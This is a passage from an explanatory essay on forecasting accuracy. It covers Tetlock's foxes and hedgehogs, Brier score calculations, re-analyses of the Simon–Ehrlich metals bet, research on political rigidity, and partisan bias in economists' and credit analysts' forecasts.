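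The experiment shows that people can learn to forecast better. Some of these habits are fox-like, so the result makes it more plausible that open-minded reasoning causes better forecasts. But the training taught many things at once, and the benefit may have come mostly from the advice to check base rates.

### When considering more possibilities made foxes worse

Tetlock also tried to make experts more open-minded, but it went badly. He gave some of them scenario exercises, which asked them to imagine different ways the future could unfold and give each a probability. Planners often use such exercises to stop people fixating on a single outcome, so one would expect them to help hedgehogs most.

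In one exercise, from around the time of Quebec's referendum on independence, experts estimated how likely Canada was to break up. Their probabilities for this simple question added up to 1, as they should. The experts then considered more detailed scenarios, which combined separatist election victories, referendum results, economic downturns and different levels of hostility. According to Collins, the probabilities for these scenarios added up to 1.58 on average, and to 2.09 for foxes. Each scenario seemed plausible on its own, and foxes were more willing to take each one seriously.

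Experts then had to adjust their numbers to add up to 100%, but this didn't correct the distortion. Suppose a fox first gives Canada a 20% chance of breaking up. She then considers four ways it could happen, gives each 30%, and gives 89% to Canada staying together. The total is 209%. When she scales these numbers down to total 100%, the chance of a break-up is 120 ÷ 209, or 57%. It has nearly tripled, although she has learned nothing new about Canada. Canada stayed together, so her Brier score would have risen from 0.04 to 0.33.

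Hedgehogs dismissed the scenarios that didn't fit their theories and mostly returned to their original forecasts, so their accuracy hardly changed. The foxes' accuracy fell to the hedgehogs' level. LeCompte describes the evidence on accuracy as limited, so the exact size of the harm is uncertain. The finding that probabilities added up to more than 1 is easier to trust, because such totals are wrong whatever happens later.

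The exercises made experts consider more possibilities without giving them any more evidence about which were likely. Actively open-minded thinking includes weighing the evidence fairly, and someone who overestimates the probability of every vivid story isn't doing that. In the first year of the later tournament, the researchers also tried a form of scenario training that taught forecasters to imagine new futures and use decision trees. They dropped it for the second year and kept the probability training, which had worked better.

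## Why dogmatic optimists and dogmatic pessimists both scored badly

Tetlock's hedgehogs included people who expected abundance and people who expected ruin, and they forecast badly as a group. To see how opposite beliefs can lead to similarly poor scores, we need to distinguish direction, extremity and dogmatism. A belief's direction is whether it is, for example, optimistic or pessimistic about growth, and its extremity is how far it is from the middle. A person is dogmatic if they hold a belief with more confidence than the evidence allows and resist revising it.

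Forecasters who expect the same outcome can differ greatly in confidence. Tetlock told Knowledge at Wharton that before the 2016 American presidential election, the best political experts gave Hillary Clinton about a 70% chance of winning, while the most overconfident gave her 95% or 98%. She lost, so a 70% forecast received a Brier score of 0.49 and a 98% forecast received 0.96. One election can't prove that 70% was the right number, but the penalty for a wrong forecast rises steeply with confidence.

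An extreme belief need not be dogmatic. Suppose an economist believes, unlike most of her colleagues, that no shortage of raw materials will ever hold back growth for long. She isn't dogmatic if she can say which price movements would change her mind, and if she gives copper only a 65% chance of getting cheaper over the next ten years because a war or a mine closure could outweigh the trend. A centrist can be dogmatic too, for example by being certain that every political crisis will end in compromise.

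Whether experts lean optimistic or pessimistic can be unrelated to their accuracy even when how far they lean is strongly related to it. Imagine that researchers place experts on a scale from 1 (pessimist) to 7 (optimist), with equal numbers on each side. Experts at 4 have an average Brier score of 0.20, those at 3 and 5 have 0.21, those at 2 and 6 have 0.24, and those at 1 and 7 have 0.29. The correlation between position and score is zero because the two sides mirror each other. To find the relation, the researchers have to measure each expert's distance from the middle, so that 1 and 7 both count as 3.

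### Extremity hurt hedgehogs but not foxes

LeCompte reports that among Tetlock's experts, moderates forecast better than extremists on all three belief scales (left-right, realist-idealist and optimist-pessimist). But the effect of extremity depended on thinking style, significantly hurting hedgehogs' accuracy and slightly helping foxes'.

The invented scores below show how both findings can be true.

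| Average Brier score | Moderate beliefs | Extreme beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Foxes | 0.19 | 0.18 |
| Hedgehogs | 0.22 | 0.28 |

If each column contained as many foxes as hedgehogs, moderates would average 0.205 and extremists 0.23. But Gardner and Tetlock write in *An Unpredicted Outcome of Our Exchange* (Cato Unbound, 2011) that hedgehogs are especially common at the extremes of opinion. If 70% of the extremists and only 30% of the moderates were hedgehogs, the averages would be 0.25 for extremists and 0.20 for moderates. The gap would double even though nobody's accuracy had changed. Someone who saw only the averages would overestimate how much an extreme belief by itself reduces accuracy.

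The benefit to foxes is the less certain part of this result. To test whether extremity affects foxes and hedgehogs differently, researchers have to compare two differences, each with its own sampling error. With four equal groups, the margin of error is twice as large as in a comparison between two halves of the sample. It is larger still if one group is small, as extreme foxes probably were. LeCompte also describes the best forecasters overall as "moderate foxes", so the advantage of extreme foxes deserves little weight. It is safer to conclude only that extremity did not visibly harm foxes.

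LeCompte suggests that extreme hedgehogs may be especially prone to overconfidence. Suppose an expert's theory implies a 90% chance of fast growth in a country where the past record suggests 50%. A hedgehog who trusts the theory completely says 90%. A fox with the same theory might move only a quarter of the way from the record to the theory and say 60%. If the theory is worthless and fast growth happens half the time, the hedgehog's average score is 0.41 and the fox's is 0.26 (lower is better). If the theory is partly right, the fox still benefits from it somewhat.

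### Why opposite errors can earn the same score

These scores follow from the identity for the Brier score in the first section. A forecaster who gives the same probability, p, to every event has zero discrimination. If the events happen with frequency b, only uncertainty and calibration error are left:

Brier score = b(1 − b) + (p − b)²

Squaring the gap between p and b removes its sign, so a forecast that is 40 percentage points too high worsens the score as much as one that is 40 points too low.

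The table applies the formula to four forecasters, who are estimating the chance that things will turn out well.

| Forecaster | Probability of a good outcome | Score if 50% turn out well | Score if 80% turn out well | Score if 20% turn out well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dogmatic optimist | 0.9 | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.65 |
| Mild optimist | 0.6 | 0.26 | 0.20 | 0.32 |
| Mild pessimist | 0.4 | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.20 |
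| Dogmatic pessimist | 0.1 | 0.41 | 0.65 | 0.17 |

When half of the events turn out well, scores depend heavily on how extreme the forecasts are, but not on whether they lean optimistic or pessimistic. When 80% turn out well, leaning optimistic helps a great deal, and the dogmatic optimist scores best. The dogmatic pessimist would score best if 80% turned out badly. If good and bad periods were equally common, each forecaster's average score would match the 50% column, and the two dogmatists would tie for last.

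Dogmatists therefore score well when a large majority of events turn out as they expect. The forecaster who says 0.9 beats the one who says 0.6 only if more than 75% of events turn out well, because 0.75 is halfway between the two forecasts. The dogmatic optimist beats the mild optimist by 0.03 in the good period but loses by 0.33 in the bad period.

Optimists and pessimists score equally only when outcomes are mixed, as in the earlier example of fast-growing and slow-growing regions. Questions about a single technology such as AI might lack that mix during a run of surprises in one direction, and dogmatists who happened to lean that way could then score well without reasoning well.

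The formula covers only people who give every event the same probability. Real hedgehogs could partly distinguish events that would happen from those that wouldn't, which would improve their discrimination. But another of Tetlock's results suggests that much of their inaccuracy came from opposite errors, which cancel out when forecasts are averaged. Collins reports that the hedgehogs' average forecast was more accurate than 95% of individual hedgehogs, while the foxes' average beat only about 70% of individual foxes. The two averages were about equally accurate.

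A general rule explains why averaging helps people whose errors differ:

average individual score = score of the average forecast + variance of the forecasts

The variance is the average squared distance between each person's forecast and the group's average. Suppose half of a group forecasts 0.9 and the other half forecasts 0.1, for events that happen half the time. The group's average forecast is 0.5 and the variance is 0.4² = 0.16. Each person scores 0.41, but the average forecast scores 0.41 − 0.16 = 0.25. If everyone had forecast 0.9, the variance would be zero and averaging would not improve the score. Averaging improved the hedgehogs' score a lot, so they must have disagreed widely, and many of their errors must have cancelled out.

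So someone who can consult only hedgehogs should average forecasts from opposing camps, but the panel needs to be reasonably balanced. If 80 people said 0.9 and 20 said 0.1, the average forecast would be 0.74 and would score 0.31, worse than forecasting 0.5 every time.

### The Simon–Ehrlich bet in other decades

The bet between Julian Simon and Paul Ehrlich covered a single decade, so its result depended heavily on timing. Simon, the optimist, let Ehrlich choose the raw materials and the period. An Our World in Data article on Voronoi, a site for data charts, reports that they bet $1,000, with $200 on each of five metals (chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten). The loser would pay the change in the basket's price after inflation. By 1990 all five metals were cheaper, and Ehrlich sent Simon a cheque for $576.07, according to Human Progress' *Update on the Five Metals from the Simon–Ehrlich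 Bet*. The payment reflected a 36% fall in the metals' average price after inflation. It exceeded 36% of $1,000 because it was in 1990 dollars, which were worth less than 1980 dollars.

In *Luck or skill*, Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski (2010) imagined two people making the same bet in every year from 1900. The pessimist, who took Ehrlich's side, won 62% of the 99 ten-year bets and had an average return of 12.8% across all 99. When each bet lasted 25 years, the pessimist won 59.5% of 84 bets. The original decade was among the fifteen worst of the 99 for Ehrlich's side, and the best was 1998 to 2008.

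These figures also show how a dogmatist can be right more often than the other side and still forecast badly. Prices fell in 38.4% of the ten-year periods. A dogmatic optimist who gave a fall a 90% chance every time would have a Brier score of 0.50, and a dogmatic pessimist who gave it 10% would score 0.32. The pessimist would do much better than the optimist, but both would do worse than someone who said 50% every time and scored 0.25.

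Even the pessimist's 62% win rate is weak evidence that prices tend to rise. Neighbouring ten-year bets share nine of their ten years, so the 99 results are far from independent and cover only about ten separate decades. If each side had an even chance in each decade, the pessimist would still have a 38% chance of winning at least six of the ten.

Kiel and colleagues cite two earlier re-runs of the bet that favoured Simon. McClintick and Emmett (2005) found that he would have won five of the twentieth century's ten decades by large margins, as well as a single bet over the whole century. Perry (2008) found that he would have won again from 1990 to 2000. Kiel and colleagues object that both studies looked at only a fraction of the possible periods and left out the sharp rise in prices after 2000. Their objection is fair, but it also shows how much the result depends on when the data end.

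Emmett and Jesse Grabowski later analyzed the bet as a financial investment in *Better lucky than good* (2022) and concluded that Ehrlich should win more often than not if he chose his metals carefully. *More evidence that Julian Simon was lucky in the Simon-Ehrlich bet* (2022), a blog post about their paper, reports that Ehrlich won 63% of simulated repeated bets. But Emmett and Grabowski found that a more diversified basket would also have lost in 1980, though perhaps by a few hundred dollars less. Ehrlich was unlucky mainly in the starting date, since commodity prices had reached a cyclical peak in the late 1970s.

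Kirchner (2025), in *The Simon-Ehrlich wager over 124 years*, similarly finds that Simon would have won in the 1980s with a much broader index of 42 commodities. Prices continued to fall through the 1990s, but China's rapid industrialization then pushed them up. In 2010, the index was higher than in 2000 but still lower than in 1980, so a pessimist would have won a bet that started in 2000 and lost one that started in 1980.

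The terms of the bet also gave the pessimist a small mathematical advantage. Suppose two metals start at $200 each, and one doubles in price while the other halves. The two changes are equal in proportion, but the basket is now worth $500 instead of $400, so the pessimist wins. Large price swings in opposite directions can therefore win the bet for Ehrlich's side without any general trend towards scarcity.

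Who wins the bet also depends on how prices are measured. The IEA's *Luck or insight*, a defence of Simon from a free-market think tank, measures them by the amount of work needed to pay them. On that measure, the five metals became more abundant by an average of 1.75% a year from 1900. If a metal's price rises by 1% a year after inflation while wages rise by 2%, Ehrlich wins the bet in dollars and Simon wins in hours of work.

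Ehrlich and the climate scientist Stephen Schneider offered Simon another bet in 1995, on indicators of environmental conditions and human health that they had chosen. Simon refused because he thought these indicators had no direct, measurable connection to human welfare, and he suggested others. *Care to Wager Again*, a two-part assessment of the offer, found that Simon would have lost by a wide margin on Ehrlich and Schneider's terms, but that the results largely favoured him on the measures of welfare he preferred.

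A short bet can show who predicted prices better in those years, but it does little to settle Simon and Ehrlich's broader disagreement about whether the planet will eventually run short of resources. Econlib's *A Longer-Term Simon-Ehrlich Bet* describes a decade-by-decade comparison by Hannah Ritchie of Our World in Data, in which Simon won some decades and Ehrlich won others. Ritchie points out that ten years is hardly the long run, which Simon especially cared about.

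### Too much change, in both directions

Optimistic and pessimistic hedgehogs both expected too much change. LeCompte reports that extreme optimists overestimated the chance of change for the better, extreme pessimists overestimated the chance of change for the worse, and both groups lowered the hedgehogs' average.

Suppose that, over many three-way questions, things get worse 25% of the time, stay about the same 50% of the time and get better 25% of the time. The table gives expected Brier scores, averaged over the three outcomes.

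| Forecaster | Worse | About the same | Better | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doomster hedgehog | 70% | 20% | 10% | 0.31 |
| Boomster hedgehog | 10% | 20% | 70% | 0.31 |
| Expects change, but takes no side | 40% | 20% | 40% | 0.25 |
| Equal probabilities | 33% | 33% | 33% | 0.22 |
| Fox with a mild optimistic lean | 20% | 50% | 30% | 0.21 |

The two hedgehogs disagree about the future, but both give only a 20% chance to stability, which occurs half the time. The third forecaster makes the same mistake without leaning either way, and also does worse than someone who assigns equal probabilities. In this example, underestimating stability accounts for a little under half of the hedgehogs' avoidable error, and leaning to one side accounts for the rest. The fox also leans towards optimism, but this adds almost nothing to the fox's error.

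A big theory can lead to this mistake because it usually describes a force pushing events one way. Tetlock gave Knowledge at Wharton the example of an expert who confidently explains why fundamentalists will seize power in Saudi Arabia within a couple of years. A second expert describes both the sources of instability and the powerful forces keeping the government in place, and concludes that the status quo will probably continue. The first expert may be right about the sources of instability but leaves out the reasons why the government might stay in power.

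LeCompte reports that experts overestimated the probability of change more than dilettantes did, Tetlock's term for sophisticated professionals forecasting outside their specialty. Experts may have done so because they can think of more ways a government might fall, which doesn't help if they forget how rarely governments fall.

The error can also grow with the forecast's length, which may help explain why hedgehogs did so badly on long-range questions in their own fields. Suppose a hedgehog's theory implies that a government has a 20% chance of collapsing each year, and the true chance is 5%. Her one-year forecast is 15 percentage points too high. Over five years, her theory implies a 67% chance of collapse (1 − 0.8⁵), while the true chance is 23% (1 − 0.95⁵), so her forecast is about 45 points too high. Its squared error is almost nine times that of the one-year forecast. LeCompte similarly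 suggests that hedgehogs became less accurate as they projected their rigid views further ahead.

Some hedgehogs replied that Tetlock's questions didn't look far enough ahead. They argued that irreversible trends were under way, so the distant future was clear even if particular events were hard to time. As Collins summarizes the answer, hedgehogs held such different ideologies that only a few of them could be right about any long-term trends. If one hedgehog expects world socialism, another a free-market boom and a third ecological collapse, at least two are wrong, but their disagreement doesn't show which one, if any, is right.

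Expecting little change also doesn't suit every time horizon. Tetlock told Knowledge at Wharton that people expect too much change in the short term and too little in the long term. The questions in his main study mostly covered the next one to five years, so the results support expecting little change over those periods, but they aren't good evidence that the world will look much the same in fifty years.

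### The defence of the "right mistake"

Hedgehogs could accept that they had exaggerated some risks and still argue that they had made the right mistake. Some supporters of the Iraq invasion defended overestimating the threat from Saddam Hussein this way, arguing that a false alarm was much less dangerous than missing a real threat. The Brier score does not account for this difference. A forecaster gets the same score, 0.81, whether she gives an attack a 90% chance and it doesn't happen or gives it a 10% chance and it does.

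Tetlock adjusted his scores to account for this argument. Value-adjusted scores weight each kind of error by how much harm the forecaster thinks it does. Collins reports that none of these adjustments let the hedgehogs catch up with the foxes.

An invented example suggests why it was hard to adjust the scores in a way that helped hedgehogs as a group. In the example, disasters happen in 10% of cases. A doomster always gives them a 50% chance, a boomster 0%, and a fox 15%. We can adjust the scores by multiplying the squared error by five, either for missed disasters or for false alarms.

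| What counts most | Doomster | Fox | Boomster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed disasters count five times as much | 0.35 | 0.38 | 0.50 |
| Both errors count the same | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| False alarms count five times as much | 1.15 | 0.17 | 0.10 |

Each dogmatist can beat the fox if we score the forecasts by that dogmatist's values, but the values that help the doomster hurt the boomster, and vice versa. In all three rows, the two hedgehogs' average score is worse than the fox's. In this example, their average would beat hers only if missed disasters counted more than nine times as much as false alarms, so a sufficiently lopsided adjustment could have worked in principle.

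Even in the first row, the doomster won partly because the fox gave her honest probability without allowing for the special scoring. If she had known that a missed disaster would count five times as much, she could have raised her forecast from 15% to 47%. Her score would then have been 0.34, slightly better than the doomster's. An accurate forecaster can adjust for the stakes, but someone who hears only an exaggerated forecast can't tell how much of it comes from the evidence and how much from fear of the outcome.

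Estimating the probability first and considering the stakes separately is therefore more useful. In this example, the true risk of disaster is 10%, the fox estimates 15% and the doomster estimates 50%. If the disaster would cost $100 million and full protection costs $5 million, protection is worth buying whenever the risk is above 5%, so the fox would correctly buy it. If protection costs $20 million, the threshold is 20%. The fox would correctly decline to buy it, but the doomster would spend $20 million to avoid an expected loss of $10 million.

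The economist John Cochrane, who defended hedgehogs in the Cato Unbound debate, also recommends insuring against events based on both how painful and how likely they are. This is a good argument for preparing for unlikely disasters, and it doesn't require exaggerating their probability.

The hedgehogs' boldness sometimes produced forecasts that few others made. In his 2007 talk, Tetlock credited them with foreseeing the civil war in Yugoslavia, Iraq's invasion of Kuwait and the collapse of the internet bubble. But they had also predicted a global depression, a nuclear attack by a developing country and a Dow Jones index of 36,000, none of which had happened by then. If only one of ten startling events occurs, a hedgehog who gave each a 90% chance gets a Brier score of 0.73, while someone who gave each 10% gets a better score of 0.09.

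Gardner and Tetlock agree in Cato Unbound that deciding whether the occasional hit is worth so many false alarms is a value judgment. A government that responded to all ten warnings would be better off if the one real event was terrible enough and the responses were cheap. It might want to hear from hedgehogs, but it would still need better probabilities to decide which warnings deserved an expensive response.

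LeCompte lists other adjustments that did not close the gap between hedgehogs and foxes. Allowing for the difficulty of the questions helped foxes as well as hedgehogs. The two groups disputed what had happened about equally often, so correcting for those disputes didn't close the gap either. Some hedgehogs said they had been trying to influence events or attract attention rather than be accurate, but this motive was unrelated to either thinking style or accuracy.

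Cochrane defends hedgehogs differently, and Tetlock's scores don't show whether he is right. He argues that economists mostly try to predict what a policy would do, not what will happen next, and that a few firm principles help with this. His example is Milton Friedman, who correctly argued in 1968 that continued inflation would not keep unemployment down. A hedgehog who is bad at predicting next year's unemployment rate could still be good at predicting how a minimum wage would affect it.

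Gardner and Tetlock consider this possible but doubt it. They know of almost no evidence that experts predict policy changes better or worse than results. They add that a forecast about a policy is hard to score, because governments rarely adopt exactly the policy the forecaster had in mind. When the result is disappointing, the forecaster can say that nobody really tried the policy.

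## Whether ideology and thinking style can be separated

Tetlock could compare the effects of belief and thinking style only if the two were reasonably separate, and they may not be. Some beliefs might attract people who dislike uncertainty, and years among like-minded colleagues might make anyone less willing to question a belief.

If conservatives forecast worse than liberals only because more of them were hedgehogs, controlling for thinking style would remove the gap, as it did in the earlier example of optimists and pessimists about growth. Controlling for style is right for someone who already knows how two experts think and wants to know whether their politics also matters. But someone who knew only the experts' politics would still do slightly better to trust the liberal.

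Controlling for thinking style can also mislead if ideology causes that style. If conservatism made people dogmatic, and dogmatism made their forecasts worse, holding dogmatism constant would hide the harm conservatism did. The scores would look the same if dogmatic people instead tended to become conservatives, in which case their politics might not have harmed their forecasts.

Questions about thinking style may also partly measure political views. A questionnaire might count respect for tradition as a sign of a closed mind, though a conservative can respect tradition and still constantly test her own views. Suppose each camp has 50 foxes with an average Brier score of 0.18 and 50 hedgehogs with an average of 0.24, but the questionnaire wrongly classes 20 of the conservative foxes as hedgehogs. The conservatives classed as hedgehogs then average 0.22, because they include 20 better forecasters,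 while the liberal hedgehogs average 0.24. A questionnaire that exaggerates conservatives' dogmatism can therefore make them look like better forecasters than liberals classed as having the same style.

### Rigid on the right, or at both extremes?

Psychologists have argued for decades about which political camp is more rigid. Bowes, Clark and colleagues (2025) describe the main positions in *An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity-of-the-right*. The oldest is that the right is more rigid, because conservatism appeals to people who think inflexibly and need certainty. Other researchers expect more rigidity at both extremes, where ideologies offer simple answers and a clear line between right and wrong. Both could be true if the extremes are more rigid than the centre and the far right is the most rigid.

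Supporters of a symmetry thesis reply that every group resists information that threatens it, but on different topics. People on the right may hold rigid beliefs about religion, for example, and people on the left about the environment. Ditto, Liu and Clark (2018) supported this view in *At Least Bias Is Bipartisan*, after comparing partisan bias in liberals and conservatives across many studies.

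Tetlock's finding that left and right forecast about equally well is most secure if the symmetry thesis is correct. It is also fairly secure if rigidity rises equally towards both extremes, though the effects of extremity and thinking style would then be hard to separate. If the right is much more rigid, a comparison that controlled for thinking style could hide a real difference in accuracy between left and right.

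Thomas Costello and Shauna Bowes, who co-wrote the 2025 study, had already worked on *Revisiting the rigidity-of-the-right hypothesis* (Costello et al., 2023), a meta-analysis that pooled 708 estimates from earlier studies, covering 187,612 people. Social conservatism, which concerns issues such as abortion and religion, was robustly associated with rigidity. Economic conservatism had only small and inconsistent associations, which weren't statistically significant outside the United States. Costello and colleagues also concluded that earlier research had overestimated the link, partly because some measures of rigidity and conservatism overlapped in content.

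Tetlock's left-right scale was mainly about markets and government, where ideology overlaps least with rigidity. This made it easier to separate from thinking style than a scale built on religion and abortion would have been.

Recent studies may also understate the overlap among Tetlock's experts, because it may have been greater when he studied them. Acosta and Kemmelmeier, in *The Changing Association Between Political Ideology and Closed-Mindedness*, pooled 920 estimates. In the American data, which ran from 1948 to 2019, the link between social conservatism and closed-mindedness steadily weakened, while the link with economic conservatism didn't change.

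Results can differ by measure even within a single study. Costello (2022) found that people on the left and right were about equally likely to be absolutely certain of their political beliefs. But people on the right scored higher on a measure of general dogmatism, as did people at the extremes.

Most of this research can't show whether rigid people become conservative or conservative people become rigid. *A critical evaluation and research agenda* notes that the vast majority of studies ask adults, at one point in time, to describe both their psychological needs and their politics. The results also vary considerably in size and direction.

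### A test that both sides accepted

Bowes and colleagues, including Tetlock, ran an adversarial collaboration, in which researchers who disagree design a test they all accept as fair. They listed 44 measures of rigidity and dropped any that at least one of them considered flawed or mixed up with ideology. The only one left was how far people change their minds after seeing evidence.

Need for closure, which is part of Tetlock's fox-hedgehog scale, was on the list but did not hold up. But Tetlock also measured how far his experts changed their beliefs after a failed forecast, and foxes came much closer than hedgehogs to the change Bayes' rule required. This suggests that his questionnaire measured more than political opinions.

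In the 2025 study, participants rated the accuracy of political statements from 0 to 100, saw evidence for each one, and rated them again. The statements came in pairs, one favouring the left and one favouring the right, and each participant saw one statement from each pair at random. In one pair, the left-friendly statement was that the national economy does better under Democratic presidents, and the right-friendly one was that state economies do better under Republican governors. The researchers chose the pairs, and the universities they named as sources, after a trial with 2,012 people. They avoided sources that one side trusted much more than the other.

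In the first experiment, with 2,455 Americans, liberals moved 20.4 points towards the evidence on average and conservatives 17.7. In the second, with 3,726, liberals moved 14.7 points and conservatives 12.8. Both gaps are about a tenth of a standard deviation. If we assume bell-shaped distributions, a randomly chosen liberal would move further than a randomly chosen conservative about 53% of the time.

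Bowes and colleagues report a gap between liberals and conservatives of only 0.05 standard deviations when the two experiments are pooled, which is smaller than the gap in either experiment alone. This is probably a side effect of pooling. Both groups moved less in the second experiment, which had about twice as many liberals as conservatives, so pooling lowered the liberals' average more.

The table combines the results of both experiments. Each number is the average difference, in points, in how far people moved towards the evidence when they were one standard deviation more conservative or more extreme.

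| How the researchers measured ideology | More conservative | More extreme |
|---|---|---|
| General self-description | −0.95 | −1.53 |
| Self-description on social issues | −1.04 | −1.03 |
| Self-description on economic issues | −0.63 | −1.34 |
| Feelings about specific social issues | +0.15 (not significant) | – |
| Feelings about specific economic issues | −0.13 (not significant) | – |

People who called themselves conservative changed their views slightly less than others, but people who felt warmly about conservative positions on specific issues did not show this difference. Whether conservatives appear more rigid therefore depends on how researchers measure both ideology and rigidity. Extremity mattered a little more than conservatism on two of the three self-descriptions, and the far right was usually, but not always, more rigid than the far left.

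Bowes told Dolan (2025), in *Are conservatives more rigid thinkers*, that the effects were smaller than she had expected, and that earlier studies may have found larger ones because they mixed up ideology and rigidity. Her co-authors agree on the numbers but accept that readers will interpret them differently. The significant left-right differences all showed more rigidity on the right, as people who think the right is more rigid can point out, but they were close to zero, which supporters of the symmetry thesis can cite in reply.

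The test treats every larger change in belief as more open-minded. But in the first experiment, the evidence was a single sentence saying that research at a named university had found the statement to be true, so people who hardly changed their ratings may have been sensible rather than rigid. Tetlock's comparison with Bayes' rule did allow for people changing their minds too much. Extremists may also have had less room to change their ratings. A person who already rates a statement at 95 can go up by only 5 points, however open-minded they are.

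The participants were also ordinary Americans. The overlap between extreme views and thinking style may be stronger among experts, since expert hedgehogs tend to hold extreme views.

### Economists and credit analysts

Even if the two camps are equally open-minded, their beliefs can lead them to make different forecasts. An economist who thinks tax cuts raise growth has a reason to expect more growth under a president who cuts taxes.

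*Partisan Bias in Professional Macroeconomic Forecasts*, by Kay, Lakdawala and Ryngaert, examines whether forecasters' politics affect their predictions, using the Wall Street Journal's survey of economic forecasters. The newspaper publishes each forecaster's name, Lakdawala explains in an article about the study, so the researchers could look up political affiliations. The survey covered nearly 40 years and more than 300 economists at banks, consulting firms and universities. When a Republican was president, Republican forecasters predicted growth 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points higher, relative to Democratic forecasters.

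In an earlier draft that used voter registration and donation records, Kay, Ryngaert and colleagues (2023) described the same pattern in terms of Democrats' growth forecasts, which were 0.4 points higher, relative to Republicans', under Democratic presidents than under Republican ones. This figure measures the change in the gap between the parties, so it doesn't show which party's forecasts move. But Republican forecasters were less accurate under Republican presidents, which suggests that their optimism was at least part of the problem.

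The bias appeared in forecasts of growth but not of inflation or unemployment, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Partisan Bias in Professional Macroeconomic Forecasts* (2025), a blog post about the paper. The rest of the abstract, which the blog Wash Park Prophet (2025) quotes, offers an explanation. Forecasters combine data with their prior beliefs, and they rely more on those beliefs when the data are uncertain, as they are for growth. In its simplest form:

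forecast = weight × prior belief + (1 − weight) × what the data suggest

Suppose a Republican economist expects 3% growth from a president's policies, a Democrat expects 2%, and the data suggest 2.2%. If both give their prior beliefs a weight of 35%, they forecast 2.48% and 2.13%, a gap of 0.35 percentage points. If the data were good enough to reduce that weight to 5%, the gap would shrink to 0.05 points.

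On this account, neither economist has to be dogmatic, because under Bayes' rule people should rely on their prior beliefs when the data are poor. Kay and colleagues found that Republicans became more optimistic when tax cuts were prominent in public debate, which fits a real disagreement about economics better than simple loyalty to a president. But if Republicans kept making the same mistake under successive Republican presidents, they weren't learning enough from it.

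A bias of this size would hardly affect Tetlock's scores. Suppose growth averages 2.5%, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. An unbiased forecaster would assign probabilities of about 31%, 38% and 31% to the growth brackets in Tetlock's example (below 1.75%, 1.75% to 3.25%, and above 3.25%). A forecaster who was 0.35 points too optimistic would assign 23%, 37% and 39%. Her expected Brier score would be 0.225, compared with 0.221 for the unbiased forecaster.

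Credit analysts show a similar bias, even though mistakes can hurt their careers. They use a 21-notch scale to rate how likely companies are to repay their debts. In *Partisan Professionals*, Kempf and Tsoutsoura (2018) used voter registration records to find the party affiliations of 449 analysts at the three largest rating agencies, who covered 1,778 American firms between 2000 and 2015. They compared analysts from different parties who rated the same firm in the same quarter, so differences between firms can't explain the results.

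Analysts from outside the president's party lowered their ratings by 0.015 notches more per quarter than other analysts did. This is about 9% of the average quarterly change in either direction. The effect was larger when partisan conflict was high and among analysts who voted often. In the published version, Kempf and Tsoutsoura (2021) also report that Democratic and Republican analysts' ratings diverged sharply around the 2016 presidential election.

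The analysts showed no such bias when rating foreign firms or American firms with little exposure to politics. If the bias had come from a bad mood over their party's loss, they should have rated those firms lower too. Kempf and Tsoutsoura conclude that the analysts disagreed about how the president's policies would affect the economy.

Their results on accuracy are less precise, but suggest that analysts from outside the president's party were less accurate. These analysts seem to have erred mainly by being too pessimistic, while the Republican economists were too optimistic under a Republican president.

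### How biased camps can tie

Biases that depend on who is in power can cancel out over a long period. Between 1984 and 2003, the years of Tetlock's study, the United States had a Republican president for about twelve years and a Democrat for eight. The table applies this to invented growth forecasts. An unbiased forecaster has an average squared error of 2.25, and being 0.35 points too optimistic adds 0.35², or about 0.12.

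| Who is too optimistic | Forecasters | Republican president | Democratic president | All twenty years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each party under its own president | Republicans | 2.37 | 2.25 | 2.32 |
| | Democrats | 2.25 | 2.37 | 2.30 |
| Only Republicans, under Republicans | Republicans | 2.37 | 2.25 | 2.32 |
| | Democrats | 2.25 | 2.25 | 2.25 |

If each party is too optimistic about its own presidents, the two parties are almost equally accurate over the twenty years, though one of them is biased at any given time. If only Republicans are too optimistic about their own presidents, Democrats are more accurate, but by only about 3%. A study that compared average accuracy over the whole period would probably miss both patterns, so researchers have to separate the years by the president's party to find them.

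Tetlock's questions covered many countries, whose governments changed at different times, so such biases had even more chance to cancel out.

Someone who needs a growth forecast should consider the forecaster's party, especially when that party holds the presidency. Averaging a Republican's forecast with a Democrat's would also help, as it does with hedgehogs who hold opposing views.

Party records don't show how people reason, so we can't tell from these studies whether open-minded partisans are less biased than dogmatic ones. If they are, thinking style would help identify whose politics are more likely to bias their forecasts. But if the bias comes from ordinary disagreement about tax cuts, a careful and self-critical economist could have it too.

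### Whether forecasting makes people more moderate

Belief and style may also be hard to separate because forecasting can change people's beliefs. Tetlock and colleagues argued in 2014 that tournaments could make debates less polarized by letting people compare the track records of rival camps. Barbara Mellers, Tetlock and Hal Arkes later tested whether forecasters' own politics became more moderate.

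In an abstract that appears in Marginal Revolution's *Forecasting tournaments, epistemic humility and attitude depolarization* (2018), Mellers, Tetlock and Arkes explain why they expected tournaments to make people less sure of their own side and less inclined to see the other side as extreme. People often talk as if a president will either start a ruinous trade war or rescue American factory workers. In a tournament, they have to turn such beliefs into probabilities and see how accurate they were.

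In a two-year tournament about events in the United States, active forecasters had less polarized policy preferences than people who didn't forecast, according to a summary by Good Judgment, the forecasting company that grew out of the Good Judgment Project. The forecasters also described their own politics as more moderate and attributed more moderate views to their opponents. The summary doesn't include the size of these differences.

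The result fits the idea that forecasting makes people more moderate, but moderates may also be more willing to keep forecasting for two years. Suppose a tournament starts with equal numbers of moderates and partisans. If 80% of the moderates and 50% of the partisans stay active, moderates will make up 62% of the active forecasters, even if nobody's views have changed. Random assignment at the start would not remove this problem if partisans were more likely to drop out.

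A later experiment tested whether seeing other people's views was the useful part. Chen (2023), in *Exposure to Similar vs. Diverse Perspectives in Forecasting Tournaments on Human Welfare*, studied 518 members of the public who forecast trends in climate, the economy and war. After making their own forecasts, participants saw others that supposedly came from teammates. The researchers had chosen these forecasts in advance and randomly assigned each participant to see either similar or diverse ones.

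Seeing diverse views did not make people's forecasts significantly more accurate. People who saw similar views revised their predictions more often and afterwards rated conservatives more warmly. Everyone in this experiment made forecasts, so it can't show whether forecasting itself makes people more moderate. But the results don't support the idea that reading opposing views makes people more moderate.

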